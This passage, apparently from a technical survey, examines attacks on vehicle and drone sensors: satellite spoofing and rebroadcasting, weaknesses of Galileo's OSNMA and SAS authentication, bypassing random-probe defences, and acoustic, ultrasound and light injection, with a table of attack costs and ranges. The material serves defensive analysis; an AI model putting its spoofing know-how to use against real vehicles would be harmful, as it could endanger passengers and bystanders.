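One attack can corrupt several sensors at once. Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with three cameras, a LiDAR and a radar. If two sensors give false readings, the other three can outvote them, but a single sticker visible to all three cameras may corrupt three sensors. Running a different neural network on each camera does not guarantee that they fail independently, since the patch that Liu, Lin and colleagues computed on one robot policy also worked on four others.

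The designer can count the three cameras as one sensor. The drone then has three sensors, and the limit is one corrupted sensor. The sticker is within that limit, but a sticker combined with false LiDAR echoes is not.

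## Satellite positioning, radar, motion sensors and microphones: proof of a signal's origin

The proof for the drone did not cover a false satellite signal. A receiver can try to establish who sent such a signal instead of outvoting it. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now authenticates the data its satellites broadcast. A receiver can be sure that the data came from Galileo but still calculate a position that is kilometres wrong.

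### Contents and arrival time

Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message, which describes its orbit and clock, and a ranging code, a long sequence of +1s and −1s called chips. The receiver slides a copy of the code along the incoming signal until the two match, which gives the arrival time. It then multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Because its own clock is imprecise, the receiver must solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates, so it needs four satellites.

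An attacker can falsify a satellite signal's message or its arrival time. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 m to the measured distance. The codes of ordinary civilian signals are public, so imitating them is cheap. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles by Xu, Han and colleagues, describes a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223 and misled a car's navigation from 40 m away.

### A tag first, the key later

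Galileo protects the message with a service named OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). It became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph, a recorder of driving times, that supports it. OSNMA works in blocks of 30 seconds:

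1. In the first block, the satellite broadcasts its navigation data.
2. In the second, it broadcasts a tag, a short number computed from the data and a key that only Galileo has.
3. In the third, it broadcasts the key. The receiver computes the tag itself and compares it with the one it stored.

When the tag arrives, nobody outside Galileo has the key, so nobody else could have produced a valid tag for false data. To stop an attacker from inventing a key as well, Galileo links its keys in a chain:

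K₄ = hash(K₅), K₃ = hash(K₄), and so on down to K₀.

A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Galileo releases its keys in order, starting with K₁. A receiver that gets K₅ hashes it and checks that the result is K₄, but it cannot work out K₆, because that would require reversing the hash. K₀ carries an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks with a public key.

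The guarantee assumes that Galileo keeps its unreleased keys secret, that the receiver has stored the right public key, and that the receiver's clock is roughly correct. The clock matters because anyone can use a released key to write false data with a valid tag, and only the time shows that the key is out of date. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* sets the permitted clock error at 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested two commercial receivers and two software ones. Once they had altered a receiver's clock, it accepted both replayed and forged signals as authentic, although the cryptography was intact.

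### Genuine signals that arrive late

An attacker can also rebroadcast real satellite signals without changing the message, an attack called meaconing. Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, who all work for a receiver manufacturer, report in *OSNMA* on a test vehicle exposed to both kinds of attack at Jammertest, a yearly trial in Norway where the authorities deliberately jam and falsify satellite signals. OSNMA raised an alarm whenever the attackers had made up the data. When they rebroadcast genuine signals, it reported the messages as authentic even though the vehicle's calculated position was false.

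Suppose an antenna at point A picks up the signals of all visible satellites and a transmitter repeats them 3 km away. Every signal then arrives with the timing it had at A, plus the same extra delay of about 10 microseconds. The receiver cannot distinguish this common delay from an error in its own clock, so it calculates that it is at A and gets the time wrong by 10 microseconds. OSNMA's clock check allows an error of at least 30 seconds, so it does not detect the delay.

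Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, show that this weakness affects every system in which the receiver only listens. The receiver's clock reading when a signal arrives is a sum:

reading = sending time + travel time + added delay + clock error.

A signal delayed by 5 microseconds gives a receiver with a perfect clock the same reading as an undelayed signal gives a receiver whose clock is 5 microseconds fast, and no calculation can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the delay requires a reply and a measurement of the round trip, which satellite receivers do not have.

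*Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, describes the signals as "difficult to replay", but the European GNSS Service Centre states that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing". An attacker has to wait for OSNMA's unpredictable bits before repeating them, and a receiver can look for the resulting irregularities. However, only the first moments of each such bit are unpredictable, according to *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026).

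### Making the ranging code unpredictable

Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), protects the ranging code by encrypting it on one frequency. Receivers download short pieces of the encrypted code in advance, encrypted a second time with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet released. The receiver records the radio signal when a piece is due to be broadcast, waits for the key, removes the second layer of encryption and checks that the piece matches the recording.

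In *Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models* (2025), Anderson, who works for a satellite navigation company, proves an upper limit on the chance that a forged signal passes authentication. An attacker who has not received the code has to guess each chip, and right and wrong guesses cancel out on average. For 400 ms of signal, about two million chips, the chance is below 2⁻¹²⁸ even with poor reception. The proof assumes normally distributed random noise and a receiver that does not test very weak signals. SAS releases pieces of up to 16 ms every 200 ms, so a receiver that uses one piece from each interval needs about 5 seconds to collect 400 ms.

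The bound does not cover attackers who first pick up the code with a directional antenna. Under Anderson's model, the protection fails once that antenna collects about 16 times as much signal as one that receives equally from all directions. He also acknowledges that cryptography cannot prevent delays. The receiver can reject late signals only if it has an accurate clock that does not depend on satellites. This clock would have to be accurate to within 10 nanoseconds to keep distance errors below the 3 m that the braking car could tolerate. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by 30 microseconds after half a minute, which corresponds to a distance error of 9 km.

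SAS is not yet in regular service. Galan-Figueras and colleagues report that only two satellites transmit it regularly, and at most one of them is visible at a time. That is enough for a receiver at a known location to authenticate the time, but not to calculate a position. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) article *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. ESA expects the service to be validated in 2027.

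Even a complete service would be slow for a controller. The authentication result comes at least 10 seconds after the signal, and a new key arrives only every 30 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels at least 200 m before the result can reveal a false position.

An attacker can also prevent the check by jamming the signal. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) summarises a Finnish study in which real jamming in eastern Estonia caused OSNMA failures although nobody was sending false signals. Tall buildings have a similar effect. On a drive through Calgary, Pirsiavash and colleagues found OSNMA available more than 99% of the time under open sky but less than 79% downtown. A receiver can bridge short gaps with navigation data it has already verified, which stay usable for hours. If it rejected every position without a fresh check, a jammer could stop the vehicle.

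### Probing at random moments

Radar, LiDAR and some wheel-speed sensors send out a signal and measure what returns. Unlike a satellite receiver, they can therefore vary the signal at random and check that the response varies with it.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, introduced PyCRA, a scheme that authenticates the signals an active sensor receives. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, so real responses stop too. An attacker's false signal continues until the attacker notices the silence and reacts, and any signal received during that delay reveals the attack. In a later version, the sensor first lowers its output close to the noise level, so that the attacker takes longer to notice. The proofs assume that the attacker's hardware has a minimum reaction time and that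 nobody has tampered with the measured object. Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic wheel sensors and radio identification tags, but not on radar.

PyCRA (Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) detects spoofing by switching off a sensor's transmitter at random moments and checking whether a signal still arrives. Within months, *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) bypassed this check on a medical drop counter with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. If a digital sensor takes a reading every millisecond and the attacker reacts in a tenth of a millisecond, the attacker can stop the false signal before the next reading. The proof holds only if the attacker reacts more slowly than the sensor samples, and cheap sensors often sample too slowly to ensure that.

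Randomizing a radar's signal could guarantee a minimum distance for false echoes. An attacker 50 m away cannot respond to a signal before it arrives, so the false echo must appear to come from at least 50 m away. This rules out a phantom obstacle directly in front of the car unless the attacker is there too. It only works if the attacker cannot predict the rest of the signal from its beginning, but many car radars sweep their frequency at a steady rate, which makes the rest predictable. *Next-Generation MIMO Transceivers for Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2025) describes a radar signal whose structure changes randomly between transmissions, and leaves a general theory of such defences to future work. Randomness does not stop an attacker from drowning out a real echo.

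### Signed images

Some cameras sign each photograph with a secret key stored in the camera. If the key has not leaked, a valid signature shows that the pixels are the ones the camera recorded. For a robot, the signature must also cover the time or a counter, because an old picture of an empty road would otherwise still pass the check.

Signing images at the camera rules out the pixel attack on OpenVLA if the attacker changes the images between the camera and the computer. It also exposes a weakness in the pixel limits that many certificates assume. An attacker who can write to an unsigned image stream has no technical reason to stop at 4/255, while a secure signature would reveal a change to even a single pixel. A limit such as GUARDIAN's ε therefore needs some other justification, for instance that the attacker wants to stay unnoticed.

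Stickers, spheres and projected light change the scene before the camera records it. A signature can prove that a picture of an altered road sign came from the camera, but the network misreads the picture just as it would an unsigned one.

### Sound and light that create false readings

Gyroscopes and accelerometers in drones contain a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes the weight vibrate, and the sensor reports movement that is not happening. In published experiments, this made drones lose control. In another attack, false motion readings triggered a camera's image stabilisation, which blurred the pictures and caused a driving system to miss objects or detect ones that did not exist.

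Some attacks on microphones use ultrasound, which people cannot hear but the microphone's amplifier turns into a voice command. Others hide a command in music. Researchers have used ultrasound to operate an Audi's navigation system. Light can also falsify the speed reading of drones that use a camera to measure their sideways drift. A projected pattern made one such drone follow a drift that did not exist.

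The table gives costs and ranges from Xu and colleagues' survey, whose prices date from about 2022.

| Target | Equipment cost | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | $223 | 40 m |
| Car radar | over $10,000 | 26 m |
| Ultrasonic parking sensor | $20 | 2 m |
| Gyroscope or accelerometer, by sound | $100 to $1,000 | 38 m |
| Microphone, by ultrasound | over $1,000 | 20 m |
| Microphone, by hidden commands | under $100 | over 5 m |
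| Drone's drift camera, by light | under $1,000 | over 5 m |

The 38 m range required a powerful long-range loudspeaker, so the cost listed beside it does not apply at that range. The sound is also loud enough for people nearby to notice. Radar attacks have become cheaper since the $10,000 experiment. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) cites one that uses a replica radar chip and a microcontroller board.

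Signing the sensor's output does not help against any of these attacks, because the false value arises before the output is signed, when the sensor converts sound, light or movement into an electrical signal. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) write in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that this step "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

Microphones can have a different kind of proof of origin. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses a small radar to measure the vibration of the speaker's throat and checks that it matches the recorded speech. A command from a loudspeaker or an ultrasound source has no matching throat vibration. The protection relies on the difficulty of forging the radar signal as well as the sound, not on a theorem, and it works only at close range.

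### Certificates for sound and motion

Randomized smoothing applies to sound because a recording is also a list of numbers. MMCert's certificates for emotion recognition cover a limited number of altered audio frames. The smoothing formula used for the game-playing certificates could also certify which of several commands a recording contains, but only against very quiet attacks.

Suppose a one-second command consists of 16,000 numbers, and the network recognises it with 99% probability when we add noise of standard deviation σ to each. The formula then guarantees a probability above one half for changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 2.33σ. Spread evenly, this is 2.33σ / √16,000, or about σ/54 per number. To certify against an injected command as loud as the owner's voice, we would have to add noise with about 54 times the amplitude of that voice, and no network could then recognise anything.

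The theorems about counting corrupted sensors apply to motion sensors if the attacker controls few enough of them. But two gyroscopes of the same model resonate at about the same frequency, so one loudspeaker may falsify both, and the theorems must count them as one sensor, like cameras that see the same sticker. A proof that assumes a fixed limit on sensor error, like the 3 m in the braking rule, also works in principle, but the limit would have to hold while someone shakes the sensor with sound. In experiments, sound has produced false readings that the attacker chose.

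### Origin and truth

A proof of origin establishes that a reading came from the named source, but not that the reading describes the world correctly. The table shows which manipulations such a proof excludes.

| Manipulation | Does a proof of origin exclude it? |
|---|---|
| False data in a satellite message | Yes, with OSNMA and a correct receiver clock |
| Imitated ranging code | Yes, with SAS, unless the attacker receives the code first |
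| Rebroadcast satellite signals | No |
| Pixels changed after the camera | Yes, if the camera signs them |
| Sticker on a road sign | No |
| Sound that shakes a gyroscope | No |
| Command from a loudspeaker | Not by signing; a throat check makes it harder |

To test whether a reading is true, a system has to compare it with something the attacker does not control. The drone's filter did this when it discarded a constant position reading that contradicted the velocity sensors. A vehicle can check for a rebroadcast satellite signal in the same way, by comparing the position its receiver reports with the distance its wheels have covered. This check misses a false position that starts at the true one and drifts away more slowly than the wheel sensors' error grows.

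Proofs of origin can also support theorems that assume a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. An attacker who has taken over one sensor on a shared data line can send readings in the name of the others. If each sensor signs its readings with its own key, taking over one sensor corrupts only that sensor, which makes the assumed limit easier to justify.
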